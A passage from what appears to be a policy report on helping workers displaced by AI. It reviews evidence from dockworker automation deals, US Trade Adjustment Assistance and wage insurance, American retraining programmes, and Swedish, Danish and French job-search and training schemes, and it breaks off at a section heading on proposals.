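The previous contract also banned full automation, according to S&P Global (2023). The dispute in late 2024 was mainly about partly automated equipment. Angell (2024) reported in *Zero automation tolerance* that the union broke off talks that November because employers wanted to use it. The union eventually accepted the equipment, with staffing conditions.

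Those conditions will not preserve every job. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that a partly automated crane needs less labour even with one extra worker, and that Virginia's port plans to add 36 such cranes to the 116 it has. It also reports that employers promised the extra worker for cranes already in use. But the printed contract keeps existing rail-mounted cranes at their current staffing, though local agreements may go further.

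New dockers share less of the gains. They need four qualifying years, each with at least 800 hours of work, to reach the top wage. Their starting wage was $27 an hour in the first year of the contract, when the top wage was $45, and will be $30 in the last year, when the top wage will be $63. Someone who joined in October 2026 and works 2,000 hours a year will earn about $135,000 less over four years than a colleague on the top wage.

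### Why dockers could bargain

Capital & Main attributes American dockers' high pay to their small numbers, their skill and productivity, their strong unions, and the fact that their work cannot move elsewhere. The same advantages gave them power to bargain over machines. In 1968, about 46,000 dockers could shut the ports from Maine to Texas. That year's dispute was the seventh on the Atlantic docks that the federal government had treated as a national emergency.

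Employers could also fund the benefits with a charge on each ton or hour, and because they bargained as a group, most competitors in a port faced the same costs. Registers and records of hours showed who should receive the money. The arrangements came under pressure where customers could use ports whose rules made them cheaper, such as Felixstowe and ports in Canada.

Office workers exposed to AI mostly lack the dockworkers' advantages. Few programmers, designers or customer-service workers in American private firms belong to a union. A strike at one firm would rarely stop work at others, and the firm might send the work abroad or buy it from a contractor that uses AI. No register lists everyone who does the work, as registers did at ports, and the savings from AI are harder to measure than tons of cargo. Unionised government offices are a partial exception, because their staff bargain together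 and some of their work cannot be moved.

An agreement like those on the docks would also do little for the young people whom firms have been hiring less often for AI-exposed occupations. The dock agreements mainly protected existing workers, and often gave later entrants lower pay or no guarantee.

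## Trade Adjustment Assistance and wage insurance in the United States

From 1962 to 2022, the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The programme paid for retraining and supported workers' incomes while they studied, and in its last two decades it also offered wage insurance to some older workers. German miners and American dockers got help because of the industry they worked in, but under this programme somebody first had to show that foreign competition had caused the job losses. If a programme were limited to people displaced by AI, somebody would similarly have to show that AI was the cause.

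### Help in return for lower tariffs

In 1954 the steelworkers' president, David McDonald, asked a presidential commission to back aid for workers hurt by imports. The commission rejected the proposal 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, took up the idea, and as president he made it part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which authorized lower tariffs. Jacob Leibenluft, a former White House budget official, tells this history in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

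The 1962 law, together with unemployment insurance, could pay a worker up to 75% of her old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks if she was in training. It also offered help with moving. To qualify, she had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of her job loss. In more than six years, the government received 26 applications and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969.

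### From the layoff to the classroom

Congress loosened the test in 1974, and the programme took the form it kept until it ended. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) describes how it worked. Within a year of a layoff, any three of the workers who had lost their jobs could file a petition with the Department of Labor, as could their employer, a union or a state job centre. An investigator in Washington then looked for evidence that imports had reduced the employer's sales or that the employer had moved production abroad. From 2002, it was also enough if either had happened to a firm the employer supplied or bought from. The investigator could demand confidential business records and typically decided within 60 days.

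An approved petition covered anyone who lost a job at the plant between about a year before the filing and two years after the decision, including workers who hadn't signed the petition.

Under the 2002 rules, a worker first drew ordinary unemployment benefit, usually for 26 weeks. She could then draw an allowance of the same size for another 26 weeks, plus 52 more if she was in full-time training, for a total of up to 104 weeks. She had to train to receive the allowance, though many workers got waivers for the first part of it. The median cost was about $7,500 a year for a trainee's course and $15,000 a year for extended benefits. The programme also covered 90% of the cost of looking for work elsewhere or moving for it, but these payments made up less than 0.1% of spending.

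Most trainees took vocational courses. The jobs they most often trained for in 2001–07 included computer operator, office clerk, medical assistant and nursing aide. Many people who had made men's clothing retrained as sewing-machine operators, which prepared them for jobs in the same shrinking industry.

### How many workers it reached

After the 1974 reform, the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. The Reagan administration then persuaded Congress to reduce the allowances. According to a Cato Institute account, the 1981 law also tightened eligibility by requiring imports to be at least as important as any other cause of the job losses. If a factory had cut 30 jobs because of imports and 40 because of new machines, its workers could have qualified under the old rule but not the new one. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below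 15% in 1981 and 1982. Far fewer people applied, and one expert thought many believed the programme no longer existed.

The programme grew again in 2009, when Congress admitted service workers for the first time and lengthened support for trainees. About 280,000 workers gained certification in fiscal year 2010. The next long extension, in 2015, scheduled stricter rules for July 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021). Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. By March 2026 it served only workers approved before the lapse, and the second Trump administration had proposed ending it altogether.

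Even in its better years, the programme missed most of the workers it might have helped. Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s, according to an estimate that Leibenluft cites. From 2004 to 2006, certifications covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Towns received even less help. A fund for places that lost jobs to the North American trade agreement got under $45 million and took more than three years to start paying out.

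The programme was cheap because it reached so few people, though it spent a substantial amount on each. It spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*).

### Four years after the layoff

The Department of Labor commissioned the best-known evaluation from two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. The researchers could not assign help at random, because every eligible worker was entitled to it. Instead, they matched participants with similar people on unemployment insurance who did not qualify (D'Amico and Schochet 2012, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*). They matched on characteristics including age, education, health, past earnings, occupation, length of service and local area. Most of the workers had lost their jobs in 2005 or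 2006, and the researchers followed them for about four years.

Participants spent eight times as many weeks in education and training as the comparison group. As one would expect, they earned much less in the first two years. By the fourth year they had nearly caught up, but they had not clearly pulled ahead:

| Comparison group | Participants' earnings in year four | Extra earnings needed each year until retirement to break even |
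|---|---|---|
| All matched claimants | $3,300 lower | $2,124 |
| Only claimants who had used up their benefits | About the same | $757 |

The first comparison probably makes the programme look worse than it was. Most participants received the extended allowance, which began only after ordinary benefits ran out, so they had already been out of work for months, while the full comparison group also includes people who found jobs quickly. The second comparison group excludes those people, but it may consist of workers with unusually poor prospects. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two results as lower and upper bounds.

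About half of the participants received the allowance without taking a course paid for by the programme, and they had the worst results. Older participants still lagged after four years, while younger ones had caught up. Of the participants who had trained for an occupation and were working in the fourth year, only 37% worked in that occupation. The evaluation estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, counting the programme's costs and participants' lost earnings but not any benefit from making freer trade politically easier.

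### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman compared workers who differed mainly by luck. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators largely according to how busy they were, and some investigators approved many more petitions than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help.

For each petition, he calculated the share of the investigator's other cases that ended in approval. When that share was ten percentage points higher, a worker's own chance of approval rose by about six points. The effect of approval is then

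difference in average earnings ÷ difference in the chance of approval

For example, if workers whose petitions went to the more lenient investigator earned $3,000 more on average over ten years, the gain from approval would be $3,000 ÷ 0.06, or $50,000.

Assignment was not entirely random, because some investigators specialised in certain industries. Hyman therefore compared petitions within narrow industries and controlled for each investigator's experience. After these adjustments, workers' earlier pay, age and education barely predicted how lenient their investigator would be, as one would expect if assignment were otherwise random.

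In a study of payroll records for about 300,000 workers from 1990 to 2011, workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without the programme. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

After ten years, the two groups had the same annual earnings. The gains faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman suspects that brief courses taught skills that soon lost their value. That is plausible, but states with longer courses may also have had better colleges or healthier job markets.

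In counties with above-average unemployment, approval for the programme also made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Relocation grants can explain little of this because few people used them.

Two years of training and extended benefits cost an average of about $50,000 per trainee, as much as the ten-year gain in earnings. Hyman estimates the return on this spending at between 0% and 9.1% a year. He regards this as a lower bound because the $50,000 gain is an average over all approved workers, many of whom never used the programme.

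### Why the two studies disagree

About half of the trainees in the 2012 evaluation finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun, which was a bad time to look for work. People in the comparison group had more often gone back to work before the recession. Four years is also a short time to judge a course that can last two, and the trainees' outcomes were still improving when the study ended. In its final quarter, their employment rate was 11.3 percentage points above that of the claimants who had used up their benefits.

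Matching is also less reliable than chance assignment, since researchers can match only on what they can observe. In Hyman's data, the programme's benefit appears only when he compares workers by investigator. A simple comparison misses it, because workers with approved petitions earned about the same after their layoffs as workers with rejected ones. But the two groups already differed. In textiles, for instance, the approved workers' pay had already been falling relative to that of the others.

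His results depend on borderline cases, about which investigators would have disagreed, because every investigator will approve a petition from a plant that imports have plainly ruined. Most of his plants were stand-alone factories, and he excluded anyone who had earned $50,000 or more a year, so the gain could be different for other workers. Even so, his study is the better evidence on whether the help worked, because it relies less on comparing people who merely look alike and follows them for longer.

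Neither study supports training as a low-cost solution to displacement. In Hyman's more favourable study, a worker who enters the programme at 40 earns more for most of a decade, but by 50 she earns no more than she would have without it.

### Half the gap, up to $10,000

Training is a poor investment for someone close to retirement, so in 2002 Congress added a small wage insurance scheme for older workers and in 2009 replaced it with a more accessible one. From then on, a certified worker aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive

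½ × (old pay − new pay)

for up to two years. The total could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year. (Both limits were somewhat higher from 2009 to 2011.)

| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap, per year | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $36,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $10,000, all within ten months |
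| $70,000 | $52,000 | – | Nothing, because the new job pays too much |

The two years began when the worker started a new job or when her unemployment benefit ran out, whichever came first. If the benefit ended after 26 weeks and she found work a year after the layoff, she had about 18 months of wage insurance left.

With the subsidy, a job paying $30,000 is temporarily worth $40,000 to someone who used to earn $50,000. This should lead her to search harder and turn down fewer offers. The risk is that she settles for a poor job and is still stuck in it when the payments stop.

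### Workers on either side of 50

Hyman and colleagues tested the effects of wage insurance by comparing people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. They linked Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions to payroll records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Two workers aged 49 and 50 who lose their jobs at the same plant in the same month should have similar prospects, but only the older one qualifies immediately for wage insurance.

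Unfortunately for the comparison, it also becomes easier to get disability benefits at 50, which lowers employment. To remove this effect, the researchers looked for the same jump at age 50 among workers whose petitions had failed. Those workers could not get wage insurance but did face the change in disability rules. Two years after the job loss, the results were:

| Change at age 50, in percentage points | Approved petitions | Rejected petitions | Difference |
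|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings as a share of old pay | +7.0 | −7.1 | +14.1 |
| In work | +8.8 | −7.7 | +16.5 |

Wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect then shrank and disappeared by the fourth year. Over the four years, eligible workers earned $18,260 (27%) more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630.

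Eligible workers gained mainly by getting back to work about three months sooner than others. Their first new jobs paid no less, and their new employers were not obviously worse. Hyman and colleagues think this is because people who stay out of work longer get worse offers, so returning early made up for being less choosy. Eligible workers changed industry no more often than others, although the scheme's supporters had hoped it would draw people into growing industries.

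The scheme more than paid for itself. The government gained an estimated $10,818 per eligible worker from higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits, and it spent about $3,000 on subsidies and $149 on administration. Subsidy spending was low because many eligible workers never claimed. Only about half of those surveyed had heard of the scheme.

Half of the estimated effect at two years comes from subtracting the drop in employment at age 50 among workers whose petitions were rejected. If the loosening of disability rules at 50 affected approved workers less than rejected ones, the true benefit is smaller. Evidence from age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change, is somewhat reassuring. Employment among approved workers fell by about as much then as it had among rejected workers at 50. Even without the subtraction, the savings exceed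 the cost.

The choice of comparison group also affected the results of an earlier paper. In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) used Virginia records to compare workers in their early fifties with workers in their late forties, and found small effects. According to the later study, this comparison hid much of the benefit because older workers do worse after a layoff in any case.

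Wage insurance still replaced only a small share of lost earnings. Workers in the approved group had earned about $45,000 a year before the layoff, or $181,000 over four years. In the four years after the layoff, those just too young for the scheme earned $112,000 less than that $181,000. The extra $18,260 made up about a sixth of the shortfall. The many people who never found another job got no subsidy.

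It is also uncertain whether a large scheme would work as well. Fewer than 0.3% of new unemployment claimants were eligible for this one, and employers did not know which workers were eligible. If millions of workers qualified, employers might offer lower wages and leave the government to make up part of the difference. In a slump, insured workers might also take jobs that others would have had.

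### The Canadian trial

Canada tested a more generous subsidy with a stricter deadline. In the Earnings Supplement Project, which Hyman and colleagues describe, researchers offered wage insurance to a random sample of workers in five cities. The insurance covered 75% of the gap between old and new pay for two years, but only for workers who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would have received $7,500 a year, compared with $5,000 in the United States.

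The effects were modest, and few people received the supplement. Bloom and colleagues, who ran the evaluation, blamed "an inability to find suitable new full-time work in time". The evaluation used random assignment, which normally gives the most trustworthy evidence, but the sample was small and the offer expired before many people could use it. In the American study, over 30% of eligible workers who found new jobs took more than 26 weeks to do so. The first American scheme also had a 26-week deadline and paid very few people.

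A German wage insurance scheme for workers over 50 was also hindered by its rules, which required people to apply before starting the new job. Take-up stayed low even after researchers sent out information about the scheme. The success of wage insurance seems to depend heavily on such rules.

### Scale, speed and choice

Leibenluft's three main lessons for AI are that help must grow with the number of people who need it, reach them quickly, and leave them some control over what they do next. He adds that governments should also encourage uses of AI that assist workers, and strengthen unions and ordinary unemployment insurance.

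He thinks officials worried too much about helping the wrong people and too little about missing workers who should have received help. The 1974 law created a fund that would have grown with imports, but no administration ever put it into operation. He suggests that taxes on those who profit most from AI could pay for a similar fund.

Denying workers assistance may also have strengthened demands for tariffs to delay job losses. Kim and Pelc, cited by Leibenluft, found that counties with more successful petitions were less likely to ask for tariff protection, while rejected petitions showed no such link. This suggests that people who receive help press less for protection, though it isn't proof, because counties differ in other ways.

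Delays were a persistent problem, and even successful applicants often waited months or years between losing their jobs and receiving services. Leibenluft wants a legal time limit, automatic eligibility for workers in high-risk occupations, and help that can begin before a layoff. D'Amico and Schochet found that people who entered training sooner did better, although this may be because more motivated workers signed up first.

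Enrolling workers in training quickly can leave them less time to choose well. The 2002 rules set a deadline of 8 or 16 weeks for enrolling, and some officials felt that it rushed people into decisions while they were still upset about losing their jobs. Leibenluft favors better coaching over large training vouchers, because poorly regulated private colleges have a bad record. He also points to the automation funds that unions and employers set up in the 1960s. At the meatpacking company Armour, the fund's managers learned from early failures and changed the mix of retraining and relocation help.

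### Proving why a job was lost

Investigators struggled to establish why workers had lost their jobs, even when their employer was competing with a foreign factory. Hyman and colleagues note that separating the effects of trade from those of automation took considerable discretion. A worker's chance of approval therefore depended on which investigator read the petition, and Hyman's study of training would have been impossible without that variation.

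Layoffs caused by AI would be harder to identify than layoffs caused by trade. Imports pass through customs, and a company that moves a production line to Mexico leaves a record of it. But suppose an insurance company cuts its claims staff from 60 to 40 in the same year that it installs an AI system, loses a large client and merges two offices. Even its managers may not know how many of the 20 jobs were lost because of AI. Companies already have reasons to blame layoffs on AI, and a new tax on AI would give them a reason to blame something else, such as a lost client.

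AI can also displace workers at firms that never adopt it. A translation agency, for example, may close because its customers have started using AI. Trade Adjustment Assistance addressed a similar problem in 2002 by extending eligibility to suppliers' workers, but investigators then had to establish the cause of job losses at a second company as well.

The Century Foundation has proposed extending the programme to all workers permanently displaced by trade, technology or major changes in government policy. For automation, officials would use a published list of affected occupations along with information about the particular layoff. A list would make decisions faster and more consistent, but it would go out of date quickly, and two people laid off on the same day could receive different help because of their job titles.

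The alternative is to help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. In 1973, President Nixon proposed replacing the trade programme with better unemployment benefits for everyone. Leibenluft favours a high level of support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those hit especially hard by a new kind of shock. Otherwise, he argues, a well-paid worker displaced by AI could get far more than a low-paid one who lost her job for another reason.

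Dropping the test would save time but bring in many more people. In 2023–25, about 1.1 million Americans a year lost jobs they had held for at least three years. If half of them took part at the old programme's average cost of $27,000, this would cost about $15 billion a year, compared with the $441 million the programme spent in 2021. Wage insurance would cost less per person and could direct money to people who have lost pay without requiring proof of cause. It would require only evidence that workers lost their jobs involuntarily and records of their old and new wages.

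## Retraining displaced workers in the United States and Scandinavia

The United States already has a retraining programme that is open to displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014, workers who have lost their jobs and are unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry can get help at a public job centre. Sweden and Denmark also help displaced workers whatever the cause, and both spend a much larger share of national income on it.

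### What American job centres offer

A worker who visits a job centre can search listings on her own, get advice from a counsellor and sometimes receive a voucher for a training course. About 500,000 people a year use the programme's services for low-income adults and displaced workers, and about 200,000 of them get vouchers. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) estimates that the vouchers cost about $500 million a year, or about $2,500 each. That is a twentieth of what Jacobson and colleagues thought a displaced worker in Pennsylvania would need, and adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

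Voucher holders must choose among about 7,000 approved providers and 75,000 courses, with little information for comparing their results, according to Jacobs in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. About 40% of trainees prepare for low-wage support jobs such as nursing assistant, which employers need to fill but which often don't lead to better jobs.

### What 23 million records show

Jacobs and Canedy analysed about 23 million completed periods of participation from 2017 to 2023. To see whether people moved into work that was harder to automate, they gave each period a score between −1 and 1:

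score = 0.5*W* + 0.25*C* + 0.25*M*

*W* measures the change in pay, *C* the move away from routine mental tasks, and *M* the move away from routine manual tasks. A score of zero means no change. Because pay counts for half, a cashier who takes another cashier job at a higher wage scores above zero, even though her work is as easy to automate as before.

The median score was 0.01. Among participants with good enough records, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Only about 5% of the periods included training, partly because the records cover millions of people who came just for help with their job search. Of the people who trained, 61% scored above zero, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

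Even these results probably make the programme look more effective than it was. Jacobs and Canedy could calculate a score for only about 1% of the periods, because they needed a person's pay and occupation both before and after. The results therefore exclude people who left the programme and found no work. The local offices that keep complete records may also be the better-run ones.

Many people also seek help when their earnings are unusually low. Suppose a cook normally earns $7,000 a quarter but earns $4,000 after his restaurant cuts his hours. If he enrols in a course and a year later is earning $7,000 a quarter again, his score rises even if the course taught him nothing. Trainees had earned about half as much as other participants before they enrolled, so they had more room to recover.

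Jacobs and Canedy recommend apprenticeships because 71% of apprentices scored above zero, compared with 59% of people on ordinary occupational courses. But the apprentices' average score was slightly lower, and their work became no less routine. Apprentices also have a job from the start, so the result may have more to do with having an employer than with the training.

The measure of routine work suits the computerisation of past decades better than it suits AI. A warehouse worker who became a paralegal would have moved to less routine work, but AI can quite possibly do more of a paralegal's work than of a warehouse worker's.

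### Workers from AI-exposed jobs

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion about the same programme in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* They matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help, had worked in the same broad group of occupations with similar exposure to AI, and had left the programme in the same year. They also matched each pair as closely as possible on characteristics such as age, education and location.

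In the three quarters after training, workers from occupations with above-average AI exposure earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched comparison workers. Those who trained for another AI-exposed occupation gained less, about $1,040 per quarter. Customer service representatives often moved instead into physical jobs such as driving trucks.

In a later version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the increase mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, whereas the earlier version stressed the shortage of workers in those years. Both explanations could be right, since a newly qualified driver earns most when haulage firms are short of drivers. If so, the gain might well shrink in a slump.

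Trainees may differ from their matches in ways the records do not capture, such as motivation, as in the matched study of Trade Adjustment Assistance. The 2025 analysis covers only about 108,000 of 1.67 million training periods, mainly because most records lack occupation codes. It leaves out people who had no earnings after training, although Hyman and colleagues report that including them barely changes the result.

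### When chance decides who gets help

Random assignment keeps differences in motivation from biasing the comparison. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes an experiment in which job centres in 28 randomly chosen areas assigned people by lottery to three levels of help between 2011 and 2013. The limits on the help people could receive lasted 15 months, and the researchers surveyed them for 30 months.

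| Help available | Enrolled in any training | Average earnings over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Basic services | 34% | About $36,100 |
| Basic services and staff help | 41% | $43,211 |
| Basic services, staff help and training vouchers | 50% | $39,528 |

People who could get vouchers earned $3,684 less than those who could get only staff help, but the difference was not statistically significant. In government earnings records covering three years, the difference was $1,451, which was also not significant. By the end, the voucher group had roughly caught up.

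The experiment was a weak test of training because many people without vouchers found courses anyway. Access to vouchers raised enrolment by only nine percentage points. If training had raised each extra trainee's earnings by $5,000, the whole group's average earnings would have risen by only $450, too little to detect.

Mathematica estimated that offering vouchers had a net cost to society of about $5,000 per person, and more than $11,000 per displaced worker. Most of the cost for displaced workers comes from earnings differences that are not statistically significant, so the estimate does not establish that training harms them. There is stronger evidence that training often fails to lead to the intended job. Only 41% of people in the voucher group who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it, about the same share as under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

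The results for staff help were much clearer. It raised earnings by 20% in the survey and by 7%, or about $3,300 over three years, in the government records. The extra services cost less than $1,000 per person. Yet people in this group reported only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help, on average, than people with basic services. Half an hour with a counsellor seems unlikely to raise someone's earnings by $7,000, so the lower estimate is more believable. Counsellors may also have helped people choose better courses, since this group was more likely to gain a qualification.

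### Training for jobs that employers need to fill

Sector programmes have the best results of any American training. A local organisation finds out which well-paid jobs nearby employers want to fill, often in health care, manufacturing or information technology. It interviews and tests applicants, trains those it accepts in the skills and habits the job requires, and helps them find work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants. In the year after training, earnings were 14–38% higher than in the comparison groups. In the three evaluations with longer follow-ups, the gain was still 12–34% in the latest year available.

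Screening cannot explain these gains, because the researchers randomly assigned only applicants who had already passed it. But the results apply only to people who would pass. Katz and colleagues think the training itself mattered, partly because it gave people certificates that other employers would recognise. Their evidence includes two sites that had better results after shifting from quick job placement towards more training.

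The table gives the latest results for three programmes. The San Antonio figures come from *Project QUEST* by Social Programs That Work, which reviews randomised trials and also reports the result for Year Up.

| Programme | Participants | Gain in annual earnings |
|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, four providers | 2,564 low-income adults, including the comparison group | $2,716 in 2018, five to seven years after most had enrolled |
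| Year Up, eight cities | 2,544 low-income people aged 18–24, including the comparison group | $8,251 in the seventh year |
| Project QUEST, San Antonio | 410 low-income adults, including the comparison group | About $6,000 in years 9–14 |

WorkAdvance cost $5,200–6,700 per participant. Year Up, which lasts a year and includes an internship, cost $28,200, according to Straight Talk on Evidence. The gain in Year Up participants' earnings, $7,000–8,000 a year, would cover that cost in about four years.

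The results of WorkAdvance varied widely between providers. Schaberg and Greenberg found in *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* (2020) that Per Scholas, which trained people for IT jobs in the Bronx, raised 2018 earnings by $6,281, or almost 20%. Gains at the other three providers ranged from $787 to $2,849, and none was statistically significant on its own. Participants were no more likely to have a job than the comparison group, but their jobs paid better. Schaberg and Greenberg estimate that society gained between $5,800 and $31,400 per participant, depending on the provider. Per Scholas had run sector programmes for years, so new providers might struggle to match its results.

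The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal service that grades research, credited Project QUEST and Year Up with only one or two positive effects each. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* argues that the clearinghouse left out several recent reports with better long-term results. This argument is persuasive because gains that last seven years or more are rare in this field.

A more serious doubt is whether these results can guide planning for AI. The biggest gains came from Per Scholas and Year Up, which trained people for entry-level work in IT and, in Year Up's case, finance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms have since hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. A sector programme can change its courses, but it needs to find employers with vacancies that AI will not soon eliminate.

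### Sweden's job security councils

In Sweden, employers and unions run job security councils for people who lose their jobs. The council for white-collar workers in private firms, TRR, dates from 1974, and its counterpart for blue-collar workers, TSL, from 2004. Employers pay for the councils under collective agreements, traditionally at about 0.3% of payroll, whether or not they are cutting jobs, so the money is available even when a company has gone bankrupt.

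An accounts clerk whose employer is abolishing her job, for example, gets one to six months' notice by law, depending on how long she has worked there. She can meet a TRR adviser while she is still drawing her salary. The adviser helps her decide what to look for, prepares her for interviews and may arrange a short course. If she is at least 40 and has worked for the firm for five years, TRR can also top up her unemployment benefit.

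Displaced workers in Sweden do well by international standards. *Back to Work: Sweden* (OECD, 2015) reported that about 85% found work within a year, a higher share than in other countries with comparable data. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau et al., 2023) applied a single method to seven European countries and found the smallest earnings losses in Sweden and Denmark. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large.

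Denmark has no close equivalent to the councils, yet its workers did about as well, so the councils may not explain the good results. In the best direct test, part of her doctoral research at Uppsala University, Josefine Andersson studied blue-collar workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs. She compared those who had just enough service to qualify for a council's help with those who had slightly too little. The help had no detectable effect on whether workers became unemployed, how long they stayed unemployed or how much they earned. The next jobs of those who qualified did last longer, which suggests that they found a better match.

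Her results apply to workers who had been with their employer only briefly. A 50-year-old who has not applied for a job since her twenties may benefit much more from an adviser. Still, the value of early help is less clear than admirers of the Swedish system assume, and the councils' own figures count the clients who find work without estimating how many would have found it anyway.

In 2022 Sweden made it easier for employers to dismiss workers and in return gave workers more help to change careers. The state now pays experienced workers up to 80% of their wage, subject to a cap, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. At launch, applicants had to be between 27 and 62 and to have worked at least eight of the previous fourteen years. Job security councils advise on whether a course would improve the applicant's prospects. A new public body offers basic support to people whose employers have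 no collective agreement.

People can apply while still employed, so a clerk who expects AI to take over her work could retrain before losing her job. But the student finance agency soon received far more applications than it could handle promptly, and some people got a decision only after their course had begun. Levy Yeyati's model of the queue for new work assumes a capacity limit like this, and Sweden reached one without mass displacement. The programme is too new for its long-run effect on earnings to be known.

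### Danish caseworkers and classroom training

Danish job centres assign unemployed people to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers send far more people to courses than others do. In *What Works for the Unemployed?*, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) used these differences to measure the effect of training without running an experiment, much as Hyman used lenient and strict investigators to study Trade Adjustment Assistance.

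"What Works for the Unemployed?", a study of Danish job seekers, found that classroom training raised employment by 25% two years after job loss. If 48 of every 100 people would have been working without a course, 60 would be working with one. The gains came from people who completed the training, not from those who hurried into a job to avoid it, and the courses helped people change occupation. Workers whose old jobs were vulnerable to offshoring had larger employment losses than others, but they also gained more from training.

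A simple comparison of people who did and did not take courses would have understated the benefit of training, because caseworkers tended to send people with worse prospects. In the American data, researchers worry about the opposite problem, that the most motivated people choose to train. Whether the bias is upward or downward depends on who decides which people train, so a programme's raw success rate is of little use in either country.

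Like Hyman's, the Danish estimate applies only to borderline cases, so training everyone might not work as well. It also does not measure whether trainees took jobs that other people would have got.

### When one jobseeker's gain is another's loss

A hypothetical town has 100 unemployed people and 40 vacancies. Without any programme, 40 people find work. If a job centre helps 50 of them with their applications, 25 of those 50 might get jobs, compared with 15 of the other 50. An ordinary randomised trial would find that the help raised employment from 30% to 50%, even though the total number of people who found work is still 40.

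Crépon and colleagues designed an experiment in France to test whether offering some jobseekers intensive job-search help harmed those who weren't offered it. They studied young, educated jobseekers in 235 local labour markets. They first randomly assigned each area a share of eligible people who would be offered the help: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. This let them compare people without the offer in areas where many others had it with similar people in areas where nobody did.

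After eight months, people who had been offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But the advantage was temporary and came partly at the expense of people who had not been offered help. The harm to them was greatest where jobs were scarce and where educated jobseekers competed mainly with each other. The programme produced very little net benefit.

Mathematica's experiment could not detect such harm to other jobseekers, because it compared people looking for work in the same areas. Some of the $3,300 gain from staff help may have come from jobs that would otherwise have gone to people in the basic-services group or to jobseekers outside the experiment. Sector programmes might also help trainees get good jobs that other applicants would have got. With a few hundred participants per provider, the effect on a city's labour market would be tiny, but it might not be if New York trained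 tens of thousands of people for the same IT jobs.

The French result does not fully apply to training. If a hospital cannot find enough nurses, a clerk who retrains as a nurse takes nobody's job, and the clerical post she no longer competes for goes to someone else. Employers may also create more jobs when suitable applicants become easier to find. The experiment measured only the short-run effects of job-search help.

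The danger is greatest when many people with similar skills lose their jobs together. If several insurers in one city dismiss 2,000 claims clerks in the same year, coaching all of them to compete for the remaining office jobs will do little for the group as a whole. Some would need to train for occupations with unfilled vacancies. If there were too few vacancies, the government would have to stimulate hiring or spread the layoffs over a longer period. Programmes that do well in small trials could have much weaker results in such a year.

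### Training at different ages

Success rates in the main American programme fall with age. In the records that Jacobs and Canedy could score, 65% of participants aged 20 to 24 had a positive result, compared with 59% at 35 to 39, 53% at 50 to 54 and 47% at 60 to 64. But young people's pay usually rises quickly whether or not they take a course, so these figures are not evidence that the young benefit more from training. The figures may also understate older people's difficulties, because they leave out those who never found another job.

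The trials are more encouraging about people in mid-career. Year Up accepted only people aged 18 to 24, but Project QUEST trained adults of all ages, mostly for health care, in courses lasting one to three years. According to CBPP, an American policy institute, participants aged 25 to 64 were more likely than younger ones to earn at least $24,000 a year. This suggests that long courses can help older workers, but it too is weak evidence that they benefit more, because older people often earn more anyway.

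Older workers have less time to recover the cost of retraining. If a worker gives up $45,000 in wages to study for 18 months and then earns $6,000 a year more, she needs seven and a half years of work to break even, ignoring fees and interest. Retraining makes sense at 35 and can still make sense at 50, if the gain lasts. At 58 it probably doesn't, and a counsellor's help combined with wage insurance would be a better use of public money.

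For younger and mid-career workers, the evidence favours courses that providers plan with employers who are hiring and that lead to a recognised qualification. It is weaker for vouchers that leave people to choose among thousands of courses. But most participants in the sector trials had low incomes and no degree, and many were out of work when they enrolled. The trials therefore provide little evidence on what would help a 45-year-old accountant who earned $90,000 before AI took over her work. She might learn faster than the participants did, but few short courses lead to a job that pays as much as the one she lost.

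## Proposals for workers displaced by AI

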